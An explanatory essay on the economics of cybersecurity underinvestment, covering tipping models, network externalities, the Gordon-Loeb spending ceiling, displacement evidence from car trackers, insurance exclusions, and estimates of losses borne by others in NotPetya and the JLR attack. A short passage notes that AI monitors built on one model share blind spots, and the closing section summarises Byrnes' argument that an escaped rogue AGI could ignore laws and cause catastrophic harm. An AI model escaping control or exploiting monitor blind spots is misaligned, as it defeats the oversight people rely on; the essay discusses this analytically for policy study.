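With ten airlines, Kunreuther and Heal find that all of them screen if it costs less than $180.90 and none do if it costs more than $200. Between those prices, each airline's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. At $185, their formula implies that once three airlines screen, the other seven will find it worthwhile too, which economists call tipping. Someone who wants all ten to screen can therefore focus on persuading three, and once all ten do, none has a reason to stop. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, show that the smallest group able to tip the others is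 also the cheapest to win over.

Hospitals that depend on the same software supplier face a similar choice. A hospital's own intrusion monitoring is worth less if attackers can get in through the supplier, as they did in Romania. In some computer networks the problem is worse than for airlines, because one infected machine can reach all the others. Kunreuther and Heal find that the incentive to protect a machine in such networks approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

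The result depends heavily on the assumption that a second bomb does no further damage. If losses added up, an airline whose neighbor didn't screen would expect to lose $300 without screening and $285 with it. It would then screen whatever the others did, so there would be no tipping. Kunreuther and Heal also assume that the airlines are identical, that screening catches every bomb in an airline's own bags, and that attackers don't respond by choosing an airline that doesn't screen. In models where attackers do respond, there can be too much private protection.

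### Institutions that many others depend on

Tipping won't help if each institution prefers to do too little whatever the others do. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) describe such a case in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which they call preliminary. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. In their model, a successful attack on one financial institution can spread to others through a network. Each institution chooses how much of its own risk to remove, and each further reduction costs more than the last.

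An institution's private choice and the social optimum are

private choice = (wλ₀/κ) × M

social optimum = (wλ₀/κ) × z

The part in brackets is the same for every institution and contains the loss from an attack (w), the basic risk of one (λ₀) and how steeply the cost of prevention rises (κ). M measures the harm that an attack on an institution does to that institution, including harm that spreads to others and comes back, while z measures the harm to everyone. Harm counts for less with each further step along the network, by a factor t that measures how easily attacks spread. The shortfall is therefore proportional to z − M, the harm that an attack on the institution does to others.

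Suppose a payment processor can pass an attack to fifty banks, none of which can pass it on or back. If t is 0.1, M is 1 and z is 1 + 50 × 0.1, or 6. The processor should do six times as much prevention as it would choose for itself. If it would privately remove a tenth of its risk, it should remove six tenths. The banks have no shortfall because they endanger nobody else, so requiring the same extra effort from all fifty-one firms would be a mistake.

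Nagaraj and Lee also simulate a network of 200 firms. Requiring each firm to reach its optimum cuts expected harm by 39.1 percent, not counting the cost of the extra prevention. The parameters are illustrative, so the percentage is not an estimate for any real financial system.

Nagaraj and Lee's model has no better equilibrium for the institutions to tip into, so they favor mandatory minimums or cutting the connections between firms. Their conclusion differs from Kunreuther and Heal's because they add up the harm from every route, which makes prevention worth the same to an institution whatever its neighbors do. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline model, a plane can be lost only once, so one airline's decision affects how much screening is worth to another. Real attacks fall between the two models. A hospital that is already offline may lose little from a second intrusion that week, but thieves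 can steal from a bank repeatedly.

Contracts could also shrink the shortfall. If the fifty banks can insist on better security and pay for it through their fees, the processor will take some of the banks' losses into account. The model leaves out such bargaining and gives every firm the same potential loss and the same cost of prevention. A central firm that is much cheaper to attack, or much more expensive to protect, would need a separate calculation.

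### A ceiling on spending

Few managers could draw the curve P for a real system, but a rule that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002 needs less information. They showed that, under a broad range of assumptions about how spending reduces the risk of a breach, a firm acting for itself should spend no more than about 37 percent of the loss it would expect without protection.

That number can come from the first example, in which an organization with *v* at stake and a unit cost of *c* spends c × ln(v/c). As a share of *v*, this spending is largest when v/c equals e, where it reaches 1/e, or 36.8 percent. With $10 million at stake and a unit cost of $1 million, the organization spends $2.3 million, or 23 percent.

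In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extend the rule to losses that fall on others. They conclude that these losses raise a firm's socially optimal spending by at most 37 percent of their expected value. It is safer to limit total spending to 37 percent of everyone's combined expected losses, because the increase alone can exceed 37 percent of the added losses. For example, an organization with $1 million at stake and a unit cost of $1 million would spend nothing to protect itself. If others also stood to lose $100,000, its socially optimal spending on the curve above would be about $95,000, or 95 percent of the added loss.

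The rule gives a ceiling, which can be far above the right amount, so a funder can use it to question an extravagant budget but not to decide how much to spend. In the example with ten organizations, the nine that don't do the work have $90 million at stake, and the ceiling is 37 percent of that, or $33 million. The optimum is only $2.3 million above private spending.

Even Gordon and Loeb's ceiling fails when protection must be bought all at once. If a waterworks can remove an expected loss of $1 million only by buying new controllers for $600,000, it should buy them, even though they cost 60 percent of the loss. Gordon and Loeb rule out such cases by assuming that each dollar spent does a little less good than the one before. They also assume that a firm's risk depends only on its own spending, which poorly describes a hospital that attackers can reach through its supplier.

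### Telling which form a defense takes

A useful test is to imagine one participant doubling its effort, or stopping altogether, while the others carry on as before.

| Form | What the test shows | Likely examples | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Doubling helps everyone, and stopping hurts a little | Checking different parts of a shared library, sampling sewage in more cities | Pay for more work, starting with the cheapest provider |
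| Weakest link | Doubling changes nothing, and stopping undoes the others' work | Sites on a network without internal barriers, screening of DNA orders | Find out whether the laggard lacks money or is waiting for others, or split it off |
| Best shot | Only the leader's effort matters | Writing a patch, designing a vaccine | Fund one strong provider, or a few if the approach is uncertain |

DNA screening is close to a weakest-link public good because a customer rejected by one company can try another that doesn't screen. It isn't a pure case, since a dangerous order is still harder to place when fewer companies skip screening.

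Different steps of the same job can take different forms. Writing a patch for a software library that many waterworks share is a best-shot problem. Installing the patch is a weakest-link problem only if an attacker who gets into one plant can reach the rest.

Effort is also easy to overcount with AI. Nagaraj and Lee show that monitors built on one model share its blind spots, so ten copies of a monitor may not amount to ten units of effort. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of them removes at most half of a single monitor's error variance. Averaging just two equally good monitors with unrelated errors would remove half.

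## Checking whether private security helps or harms others

The basic shortfall model assumes that one organization's protection benefits others, and it often does. A company that removes malicious software from its computers stops criminals from using them to attack anyone else, and criminals who keep failing may give up. But stronger defenses may also lead criminals to attack a less protected target instead, which is called displacement. Where displacement is strong, private buyers can spend too much on security, and a subsidy would lead them to waste more.

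A defense may harm outsiders by diverting attacks to them if attackers can see it before they choose a target and another target would suit them just as well. If a breach in one place would spread to others, the defense also protects people elsewhere, which may outweigh the harm.

### Hidden and visible car trackers

Some of the best evidence comes from car theft. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. If someone steals the car, the company switches the transmitter on remotely and follows the signal. Cars with Lojack carry no sticker, so a thief can't tell which cars have it.

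Lojack reached Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and a total of 12 markets by the end of 1994. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) used this gradual spread to study how the device affected theft. Since a thief is just as likely to pick a car with Lojack as a similar one without it, they could treat any overall fall in thefts as a benefit to people other than the buyer.

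After Lojack arrived, auto thefts fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state. Other crimes barely changed, so thieves don't seem to have simply moved to the suburbs or switched to burglary. In high-crime areas, one more Lojack produced social benefits of up to 15 times its cost. Buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and insurance discounts fell far short of making up the difference. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that auto theft fell by 50 percent in Boston and 35 percent in Newark after Lojack arrived, though these before-and-after figures may also reflect other causes.

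The same device had a very different effect in Mexico, according to *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008). Ford installed Lojack in particular models in some states, and its dealers advertised which ones had it. Thefts of those models fell by about 55 percent, but thieves made up for most of this by stealing more cars in neighboring states, especially the same models, which Ford sold there without Lojack. Thefts did not change significantly in distant states or among other cars in the states with Lojack.

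Gonzalez-Navarro explains the difference with a thief's calculation. Stealing a car is worthwhile if

B(1 − P) − JP ≥ C

where B is the payment for the car, P is the chance of getting caught, J is the cost of going to jail and C is the cost of the attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is $1,000, J is $9,000 and C is $500, and that thieves get caught only when a car has a tracker. Theft then stops paying once P exceeds 5 percent. Hidden trackers in 6 percent of cars would protect every car in the city. If stickers marked those cars, thieves would avoid them and find the other 94 percent as attractive as ever.

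Like the stickers, barbed wire and deadbolts are visible to anyone. In computer security, an attacker can often scan a server from outside for a missing patch, but may not discover a hospital's internal monitoring until it raises an alarm. Hospitals as a group might do best to keep quiet about which of them have monitoring, but each has some reason to advertise its own, because that could send attackers to a different hospital.

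### When a breach spreads

Suppose two banks can each buy a visible security upgrade for $300,000. An attacker will strike once, targeting the less protected bank or choosing at random if both are equally protected. The upgrade has a 50% chance of stopping an attack on a bank that has it, and a breach costs each affected bank $1 million. The table shows each bank's expected loss plus any spending on the upgrade.

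| Who upgrades | If the breach stays in one bank | If the breach always reaches both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500,000 each | $1,000,000 each |
| One | $300,000 for that bank, $1,000,000 for the other | $1,300,000 for that bank, $1,000,000 for the other |
| Both | $550,000 each | $800,000 each |

If the breach stays in one bank, each bank does better by upgrading, regardless of what the other does. They both upgrade and end up $50,000 worse off than if neither had. If the breach reaches both, upgrading together would save each bank $200,000, but a bank that upgrades alone wastes its money because the attacker gets in through the other bank. The banks may therefore buy too much of the upgrade in the first case and too little in the second, even though its price and quality are the same.

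*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) studies both effects in a network of any shape. Each member chooses *q*, the probability that it resists an infection. Its chance of infection is (1 − *q*) multiplied by the chance that an infection reaches it, which depends on the other members' choices. When attacks strike at random, protecting one member also shields the members that an infection would reach through it, so they spend less on their own protection. Each member bases its spending on how well others shield it, but the socially optimal amount depends on how much it shields others. A software supplier that connects hundreds of hospitals could therefore spend far too little on security while the hospitals spend close to the right amount, much like the payment processor and its fifty banks.

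Next, Acemoglu and colleagues consider an attacker who sees everyone's protection and strikes where the attack will infect the most members. Each member's spending then pushes the attack toward others, who spend more in response, so the members together may spend too much. When every member has the same position in the network, they always spend too little against random attacks, but may spend too little or too much against an attacker who chooses the target.

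Even when attacks are random, members of a network don't necessarily spend too little. The proof of underspending in an earlier version of the paper, *Network Security and Contagion* (2013), requires the cost of protection to rise steeply enough and the network to be symmetric or to branch like a tree around each member. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) models thefts of confidential information that firms share with one another. When attackers choose their targets, firms overspend if they depend little on each other, just as the two banks overspend when a breach at one doesn't spread to the other.

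The three questions give different answers for different AI-enabled defenses. The entries below are judgments about typical cases.

| Defense | Can attackers see it? | Would another target do? | Does a breach spread? | Likely effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet AI monitoring in a hospital | Rarely | Yes, for a ransom | Sometimes | Helps, if attackers know that some hospitals have it |
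| A bank's tougher login checks | Yes | Yes, for ordinary fraud | Rarely | May harm other banks |
| A software supplier's own defenses | Partly | Rarely, if it has many customers | Yes, to its customers | Helps its customers |
| Clearing malicious software off home routers | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Helps, though attackers may find other routers |

AI could weaken displacement in some kinds of crime. A burglar can only rob one house at a time, so securing one house may send him to another. But a program can attack every exposed server at once, so patching one doesn't divert attacks to the others. Displacement is more likely where criminals still have to spend their own time on each victim, for instance to negotiate a ransom.

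### Attackers and defenders with AI

In *The Adversarial Discount*, James Bono models a contest in which both sides buy AI. The chance of a breach is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, *a* is the attacker's AI and *d* is the defender's. The function h(a) measures how much AI strengthens the attack, δ(a) measures how well each unit of defensive AI works, and *s* measures how much useful information the defender has about activity on its systems.

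The attacker's AI raises h, which makes attacks stronger whether or not the defender has AI. It also lowers δ, because attackers learn to evade a good detector or flood it with false alarms. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. In an invented example, q₀ is 20 percent, *d* is 3, and *s* and δ both start at 1. Defensive AI alone cuts the chance of a breach to 6 percent. If the attacker's AI then doubles h, the chance rises to 11 percent, and if it also halves δ, the chance reaches 17 percent. Without defensive AI, it would be 33 percent. The defender's AI therefore still halves the risk, but it cut the risk by about 70 percent before the attacker bought AI.

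More defensive AI also gives the attacker more to undermine, so the attacker may respond by buying more AI. In Bono's simulations, the attacker eventually buys less as the defense becomes too strong to be worth attacking, unless δ falls very steeply. Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and find the flaws first, but Bono expects this to offset only part of the discount, because defenders still have to repair working systems without breaking them.

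Most organizations have several attack surfaces, meaning separate ways in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. If a fixed team of analysts has to watch *N* of them, each gets only *s*/*N* of the team's capacity. Sharing signals helps because a suspicious email can warn the people watching the laptops. Let γ be the share of the information from one surface that is useful on another. The effective signal on each surface is then

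(s/N) × [1 + γ(N − 1)]

With ten surfaces, each gets a tenth of the original signal without sharing and all of it with full sharing (γ = 1). In the example above, before the attacker buys any AI, full sharing cuts the chance of a breach on each surface from 16 percent to 6 percent.

Bono proves that with one attacker and one defender, there is at most one equilibrium in which both buy AI, provided that the attacker's AI has diminishing returns and does not undermine the defense too quickly. Bono also proves that with full sharing and a fixed team, adding surfaces no longer favors the attacker in terms of what each side gains from its first unit of AI. Even so, the chance of a breach somewhere in the example rises from 6 percent with one surface to about 45 percent with ten surfaces and full sharing.

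The claim that firms buy too much private defense and too little shared detection is a conjecture, and Bono acknowledges not having derived it from a model with many defenders. The first half relies on Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that firms can overspend on security, but whether they do depends on the network. The second half treats warnings pooled across firms as a public good. A security vendor's subscription service is instead a club good, which the vendor has good reason to supply, though perhaps not to everyone who would benefit. Even perfect shared detection could not prevent an attacker from entering through a compromised software supplier, but could only help catch what the attacker does next.

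### The case against presuming market failure

Skeptics object that an externality can exist without a market failure. Dourado's *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, defines a market failure as a missed trade that would have made someone better off and nobody worse off. People often find ways to make such trades. Orchard owners, for example, routinely pay beekeepers for pollination, which economists cited for years as a benefit that nobody paid for.

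Dourado also argues that an externality doesn't always cause underinvestment. Suppose a waterworks would lose so much from an attack that it already buys every protection worth having. The town benefits without paying, but it has no reason to want the company to buy more. Dourado thinks this roughly describes private owners of critical infrastructure, who spend heavily on security and may be held back more by not knowing what else would work.

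The usual counterexample is the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company. Healey and colleagues note that it led to emergency declarations in 17 states and harmed people who weren't the company's customers. This is strong evidence of an externality, but it doesn't by itself identify a precaution that would have been worth its cost. The PHP flaws are a better answer to Dourado's point about ignorance, since many owners left a free patch uninstalled for weeks. Some may have had good reasons to wait, such as testing, but not knowing what to do can't explain every delay.

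Dourado also concedes that regulated utilities may spend too little, because their investment depends on what regulators let them charge, and calls this a government failure. That affects the choice of remedy, since a water utility that can't recover the cost of monitoring through its prices may need a change in pricing rules before it needs a grant.

Informal cooperation can also take the place of a market. Criminals use botnets, networks of hijacked computers, to flood websites with traffic. Dourado cites interviews in which security staff at internet providers described calling colleagues at other providers to stop abuse. A provider that ignored these calls risked having the others block its traffic. But these providers deal with each other repeatedly, unlike the people who make and own cheap webcams. Healey and colleagues recount how teenagers used the Mirai botnet in 2016 to disrupt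 large parts of the internet in North America. Mirai had hijacked hundreds of thousands of devices, many of which would have been safer with a changed password. Dourado suggests that the websites under attack may be able to protect themselves most cheaply, by moving to a large host. Moving may work for a newspaper, but it helps less when an attack disrupts much of the internet at once.

*The cybersecurity entrepreneur* (2024), a paper in the *Review of Austrian Economics*, judges markets by how quickly they correct their mistakes. Software companies once ignored many flaws, but customers complained, and Microsoft began releasing monthly patches in 2003. The paper cites a study that found the share of flaws patched before public disclosure rose from 40 percent in 2005 to more than 85 percent in 2008–2011. But it acknowledges that most attacks now exploit flaws for which a patch exists. Customers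 can punish a software company for slow patches, but a hospital's patients can rarely tell whether the hospital has installed them. Corrections that take years are also less reassuring if AI lets attackers exploit a new flaw within days.

The paper's best example in the dispute over shared detection is the Cyber Threat Alliance, which four security companies founded in 2014. Each member must submit at least 1,000 unique pieces of threat data a day, and members score the quality of each other's submissions, so a company can't easily free ride. By 2023 the alliance had 36 members. This is good evidence that companies can organize a club good without a government, and it counts against the stronger versions of Bono's conjecture. But the members are security companies that can sell the protection, so a waterworks that can't afford their products gains little. The alliance counts 11 million shared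 indicators a month, but this figure doesn't show how many attacks it prevented.

Dourado wants anyone who proposes intervention to prove both that a market failure exists and that the remedy would do more good than harm. Healey and colleagues are much more willing to regulate, but they also want regulators to name the failure and produce evidence of it. They admit that the research is mostly anecdotal so far, and they quote Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, who complained that little is known about the gap between the risks a business has its own reasons to reduce and those that only society has reason to reduce.

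## Estimating the losses that buyers of defense ignore

The gap that Coker complained about can be expressed as a ratio, *r*, of the losses an incident causes other people to the losses it causes the organization that could have prevented it. If an attack costs a hospital $2 million and its patients and suppliers $6 million, *r* is 3, and the hospital has a financial reason to count only a quarter of the total when it decides how much to spend on defense.

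To estimate *r*, an analyst first chooses one defense and one kind of incident, because backups that shorten an outage and encryption that makes stolen data unreadable prevent different losses. The analyst then lists the losses and works out who ultimately bears each one. If the hospital compensates its patients, that loss moves from the patients' side of the ratio to the hospital's. The analyst also has to account for losses that are someone else's gain. If a factory can't deliver for a week, it may lose $1 million of profit to a rival, but society as a whole loses much less.

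A rough estimate is enough. On the curve used earlier for the ten organizations, where each unit of effort removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk, an organization that already buys some protection falls short of the social optimum by ln(1 + *r*) units. Doubling *r* from 4 to 8 therefore raises the shortfall only from 1.6 units to 2.2. Knowing whether *r* is closer to 0.1 or to 10 matters far more, because the shortfall is 0.1 units in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

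### The customers of NotPetya's victims

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that scrambled the files of Ukrainian organizations and spread to foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk came to a halt, and the drug maker Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight listed companies that NotPetya hit, at a reported cost of $1.8 billion, and studies how the attack affected the companies that traded with them.

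The study compared 233 customers of the eight companies with companies of similar size in the same country and industry, using accounts from 2014 to 2018. After the attack, the customers' operating profit fell by 1.3 percentage points of their assets relative to the comparison group, which is about a quarter of the median company's profit. Customers with few alternatives, meaning one to four suppliers in the affected company's industry, lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The eight companies' suppliers showed no clear loss, and neither did the customers' customers.

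Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies lost, which would make *r* about 4. This dollar figure is the weakest part of the study. They describe combining the 1.3 points with the number of customers, their average assets and their profit per dollar of assets. Multiplying the published figures gives almost exactly $7.3 billion, but that assumes profits fell by 1.3 percent, when the regression found that they fell by 1.3 percent of assets. Applying the fall to assets gives nearly $120 billion a year, which is hard to believe for an attack that cost its direct victims $1.8 billion. That result is probably so high because the regression counts every company equally and the drop mostly hit smaller companies, so the average is a poor guide to losses at the largest, which own most of the assets.

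The 1.3-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.1 to 2.5. Some comparison companies may also have won business from the customers, in which case part of the measured loss was a gain for those companies. On the other hand, the study leaves out Ukrainian companies, hospitals and government agencies. The journal version, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), repeats the fourfold figure, and others are likely to quote it as a general multiplier. A safer conclusion is that customers lost money and that those with alternative suppliers were spared.

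Suppliers that NotPetya hit later bore some of the loss they had caused their customers, who became more likely to drop them and sign up with a competitor. A supplier that expects this has a reason to protect its customers, so counting only the losses from the weeks of disruption overstates *r*. The threat of losing customers is weaker for a water company because they can't switch.

### Jaguar Land Rover

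In late August 2025, hackers broke into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British nonprofit that assesses major cyber incidents, estimates that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organizations. JLR itself bore more than half of the cost, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. That puts *r* below 1, even though the losses to others were large.

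Using JLR's reported cyber costs as its share of the losses makes the ratio much too high. The company reported £196 million of "cyber-related costs" for the quarter of the attack, which leaves out the fall in sales, as Taaffe-Maguire (2025) explains in *Direct cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack*. The total later rose to nearly £260 million, according to evo (2026). Dividing the remaining £1.64 billion by £260 million gives a ratio above 6, but much of that £1.64 billion is JLR's own lost production. The fall in JLR's profits isn't a reliable measure of its share either, because American tariffs and weak demand in China hurt the company in the same period.

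The £1.9 billion estimate comes from a model, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre acknowledges that some of the model's inputs are anecdotal. The Centre counted £108 million in fixed costs and lost profit for each week that JLR's British factories produced nothing, and assumed a steady recovery from October 8 to early January 2026. But according to evo, production was back to normal by mid-November. At the same weekly rate, the faster recovery would reduce JLR's estimated loss by nearly £400 million. The suppliers' estimated losses would also fall, because the model ties them to the same production schedule, so the ratio might hardly change.

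But other omissions lower the estimate. It covers only the UK and assumes that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent. The centre's earlier estimate for a wave of attacks on British retailers, between £270 million and £440 million, was lower than the £506 million that two of the retailers gave. Taxpayers also took on some of the risk, since the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to ease the strain on JLR's suppliers, according to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain's most expensive cyber attack*. A guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower defaults, so adding the full £1.5 billion would overstate the damage.

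JLR's suppliers suffered badly, while suppliers to NotPetya's victims had no clear loss. A firm that makes seats for one model of car can't quickly sell them to anyone else, but a firm that sells fuel to a shipping line can quickly find other buyers. An analyst therefore has to ask which suppliers depend on the organization, as well as which customers do.

### A bank that cannot send payments

A cyberattack that stopped a large bank from sending payments would affect other banks within hours. No such attack has yet happened to a major US bank, so Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) simulated one in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, using records of real payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers. In their scenario, one of the five most active banks receives payments for a whole day but can't send any, so other banks' money builds up there. A bank counts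 as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fall far enough below their usual level.

On average, only 6 percent of institutions become impaired, but these hold 38 percent of the other banks' assets, because the biggest banks mostly pay each other. In the journal version (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the figure is 31 percent. If the outage lasts, the average system-wide cash shortfall grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth. In a separate scenario, an attack disables every client of a technology supplier that serves several large and medium-sized banks, and banks with 60 percent of all assets become impaired.

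None of these figures can go into *r*, because a bank that is short of cash for a day has not lost that cash, and most of the delayed payments would eventually arrive. The Federal Reserve could also prevent much of the damage by lending to the impaired banks. Turning the simulation into a ratio would require estimating how many firms would miss payrolls or fail because of the delay. The simulation does show where a high ratio is likely. A supplier with a few hundred employees could paralyze banks many times its size while losing little more than its own contracts.

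### Why typical incidents look cheap

Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, studied about 12,000 cyber incidents and found that companies usually lose little. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the cost of a typical breach at about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4 percent of annual revenue. Romanosky told eWEEK that, by comparison, retailers lose 1.3 percent to theft and other missing stock, and online fraud takes 0.9 percent.

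Schneier concludes in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that it often makes business sense for a company to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. That explains why appeals to a company's self-interest so often fail. But we can't tell from this whether society spends too little, because Romanosky counted only the companies' losses. Suppose a stolen database costs the company $200,000. The company's modest budget is about right if its customers lose $50,000, but far too small if they lose $5 million, which makes *r* 25.

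A typical cost also leaves out rare disasters. Suppose that 99 incidents cost $200,000 each and one costs $500 million. The typical cost is still $200,000, but the average is $5.2 million, and spending should be based on the average. The early data contained many thefts of personal information and few long shutdowns. At JLR, disruption caused virtually all of the loss, which was far larger than that of any known data breach, according to Cyber Monitoring Centre findings reported in *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK* (Wells, 2025). Romanosky's figures are therefore a poor guide to attacks that stop a factory or a hospital, though they are sound for ordinary breaches at ordinary companies. They also predate the AI tools that now make attacks cheaper, which could raise the number of incidents without changing the cost of each one.

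### Losses larger than the company

For very large losses, the ratio depends on what the buyer owns. Suppose a software firm worth $50 million has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, for which it would be legally liable. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the firm can lose only $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. A precaution that costs $1 million and halves the risk would cut the expected damage by $5 million a year, but it would save the firm only $250,000, so the firm turns it down.

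Economists call such a firm judgment-proof: it can't pay for all the harm it causes, so liability doesn't fully deter it. Once the possible damage exceeds the firm's value, a worse disaster gives it no further reason to be careful. The firm in the example would still stand to lose $500,000 a year if the possible damage were $100 billion. The cap affects small firms first, but a bad enough catastrophe would cause more damage than any company is worth.

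Insurance could in principle solve this problem, because an insurer with plenty of capital would charge the firm for the risk it poses and might require better precautions. This works well for risks that strike policyholders separately. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss each year, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. But if all the firms run the same AI model and one flaw can disable them together, the insurer faces a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion. The expected cost is still $10 million, yet the insurer now needs $1 billion in reserve. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for fleets of AI agents, where the risk from a shared model doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows.

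Insurers protect themselves by capping what each policy pays and by excluding the losses they fear most. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, the largest market for specialist insurance, has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The requirement followed long disputes over the NotPetya cyberattack. Merck's insurers refused to pay because they considered the attack an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the older war exclusion didn't apply.

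Exclusions for state-backed attacks leave companies unsure of their cover, because it can take a long time to work out who was behind an attack. *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack that caused $2.5 bn hit* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a Russian group for the JLR attack, but some ten months later were still trying to establish whether the Russian government had ordered or approved it. A company in that position might not know whether its policy applied until long after it needed the money.

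Exclusions for AI are newer. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Whether a business is covered for such harm in 2026 depends on which clauses its insurer has adopted and on any separate AI policy it buys. Cover for ordinary disruption also has gaps. Policies typically cover a company's own losses and the failure of a supplier, but they may not cover disruption at a critical customer, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre in Wells's report. Many of JLR's parts suppliers were exposed to this kind of disruption.

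An insurance exclusion has mixed effects on defense. A company that loses its cover bears more of its own loss, which gives it more reason to prevent an attack. But the insurer no longer has a reason to inspect the company's security, and if the company goes bankrupt, nobody compensates the people it harmed. The last two effects probably matter more for a judgment-proof firm, one that can't pay the damages it owes, because it never had enough of its own money at stake to make it careful.

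### How much to spend against a catastrophe

No company or insurer can cover a loss that includes everyone's life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers what society as a whole should pay to avoid one. He starts from the value people place on small reductions in their risk of death, which US agencies put at around $10 million per life. On that basis, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average US income. He also points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

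In his model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk. In simplified form, it should keep spending until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Here u′(c) is the benefit of one more dollar of consumption, δ(x) is the probability of catastrophe after spending x, and V is the value of surviving. The right-hand side is the fall in risk that one more dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, or about $300 billion for the United States, can be justified even if the present generation cares only about itself. Giving weight to future generations raises V, which raises the best amount to spend.

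The answer depends heavily on how much safety the spending buys. The table uses invented figures and the same curve as before. It assumes that each person has an income of $86,000, values survival at $10 million, and spreads the spending over ten years. For simplicity, it also assumes that a dollar matters as much to people after they cut their consumption as it did before.

| Risk without spending | Cost per person of removing 63% of the remaining risk | Best total spending per person | Share of income each year |
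|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20,000 | $78,200 | 9.1% |
| 1% | $20,000 | $32,200 | 3.7% |
| 1% | $50,000 | $34,700 | 4.0% |
| 1% | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $0 | 0% |

The best amount barely changes if safety becomes two and a half times as expensive, but it falls to zero if safety becomes five times as expensive. At a 1 percent risk, spending on this curve can never exceed $36,800 per person, which is Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent ceiling applied to each person's expected loss of $100,000.

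The two most important inputs, the size of the risk and how much spending reduces it, have not been measured. Estimates of the risk come from surveys and arguments, and informed people give numbers that differ by a factor of a hundred. Nobody knows how much a billion dollars of safety work lowers the risk, or whether there are enough qualified people to spend hundreds of billions a year well. The $10 million figure comes largely from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, and applying it to the death of everyone at once is a stretch. The pandemic comparison is also weaker than it looks, because much of the lost output came from people staying home to protect themselves, and because the amount society gave up is not necessarily the amount it should have. Still, under Jones's argument, anyone who thinks the right amount to spend is close to zero has to show that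 the risk is very small or that money can do little to reduce it.

Jones's answer assumes a society that acts as one, but in practice each government decides for its own country. With the 1 percent risk and $20,000 cost from the table, and if a dollar spent anywhere protects the whole world, the first dollar saves the world $5 of expected loss. A country with a quarter of everything at stake gains $1.25 of that, and if it counts only its own gain, it will stop at 14 percent of the best global amount. By the same reasoning, a country with less than a fifth of the total at stake gains less than a dollar and leaves the spending to others, even if its government accepts every number in Jones's paper.

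Governments are less selfish than this, and many defenses, such as securing a power grid, mostly protect the country that pays for them. Free riding is more serious for work that any country can use once it exists, such as research on keeping AI systems under control. A similar problem exists within countries. Healey and colleagues observe that companies spend less on security because they trust their government to protect them from foreign attackers. Until recently, governments mostly left those companies to defend themselves.

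### Defending against rogue AI

The researcher Steven Byrnes applies this kind of worry to AI systems in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do the things people do with their intelligence, such as research, planning and running a company. Even if careful developers learn to control such systems, someone less careful may still build one that escapes, and Byrnes doubts that the controlled systems would stop it.

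His reasons mostly concern what defenders would be willing and allowed to do. Like any attacker, a rogue system would need only one way to do terrible damage, such as starting a pandemic. It could also ignore the law, while defenders would have to respect other people's property and national borders. Defenders might also hesitate to let their own AI act quickly, in case it turned out to be untrustworthy too. Most would also use their systems for paid work, such as writing advertisements, as the data center in the earlier example does. If a company had its AI search for weak points in a foreign country's water supply, that country might treat the search as an attack.

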